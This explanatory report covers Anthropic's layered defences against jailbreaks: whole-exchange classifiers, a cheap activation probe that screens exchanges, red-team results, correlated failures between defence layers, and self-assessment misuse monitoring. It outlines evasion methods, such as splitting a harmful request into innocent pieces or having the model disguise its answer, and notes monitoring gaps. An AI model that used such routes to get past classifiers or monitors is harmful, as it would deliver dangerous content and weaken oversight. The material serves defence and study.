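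Anthropic found two main weaknesses in the original system. Some attackers broke a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, and others got the model to disguise its answer. The system judged inputs and outputs separately, so it could miss harm visible only when the two were read together. A new classifier that reads the whole exchange cut successful attacks by more than half, but it needed 50% more computation.

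To reduce the computation needed, Anthropic first screens every exchange with a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations Claude has already computed while answering. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier. Because a false alarm from the probe leads only to a check by the stronger classifier, the probe can be quite sensitive without annoying users. The complete system adds about 1% to the computation, and in a month of real use it refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

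Red-teamers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. More precisely, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. If the attempts were independent, one success in 198,000 gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate of about 1 in 42,000. This bound applies only to more attempts of the same kind, and Anvil's attempts against Anthropic's production classifiers later in 2026 were of a different kind.

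A second layer of defence helps less if it fails on the same attacks as the first. If safety training stops 90% of attacks and a classifier stops 95%, 0.5% get through when their failures are unrelated, but 5% get through when every attack that fools the classifier also fools the model. Anthropic combined the probe with the stronger classifier because it found that they caught different things.

Jailbreaks that get past the classifiers can also make the model less competent. Some of them lowered its score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. The loss varied a great deal between jailbreaks, and Anthropic expects that attackers could find ones that impair the model less.

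Further layers of defence are meant to detect misuse after it has happened. In May 2025, Anthropic listed offline monitoring, access controls, threat intelligence and rapid response alongside the classifiers and the bug bounty. It has since added a step in which Claude assesses each conversation for signs of misuse. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, report that this step caught 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, with false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. A 1% rate would be far too high for refusing requests, at 20 times the rate of the classifier system, but it is acceptable for choosing which conversations to examine further. The step has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

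These layers can help only where the company has switched them on. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months while its bioweapon classifiers were off.
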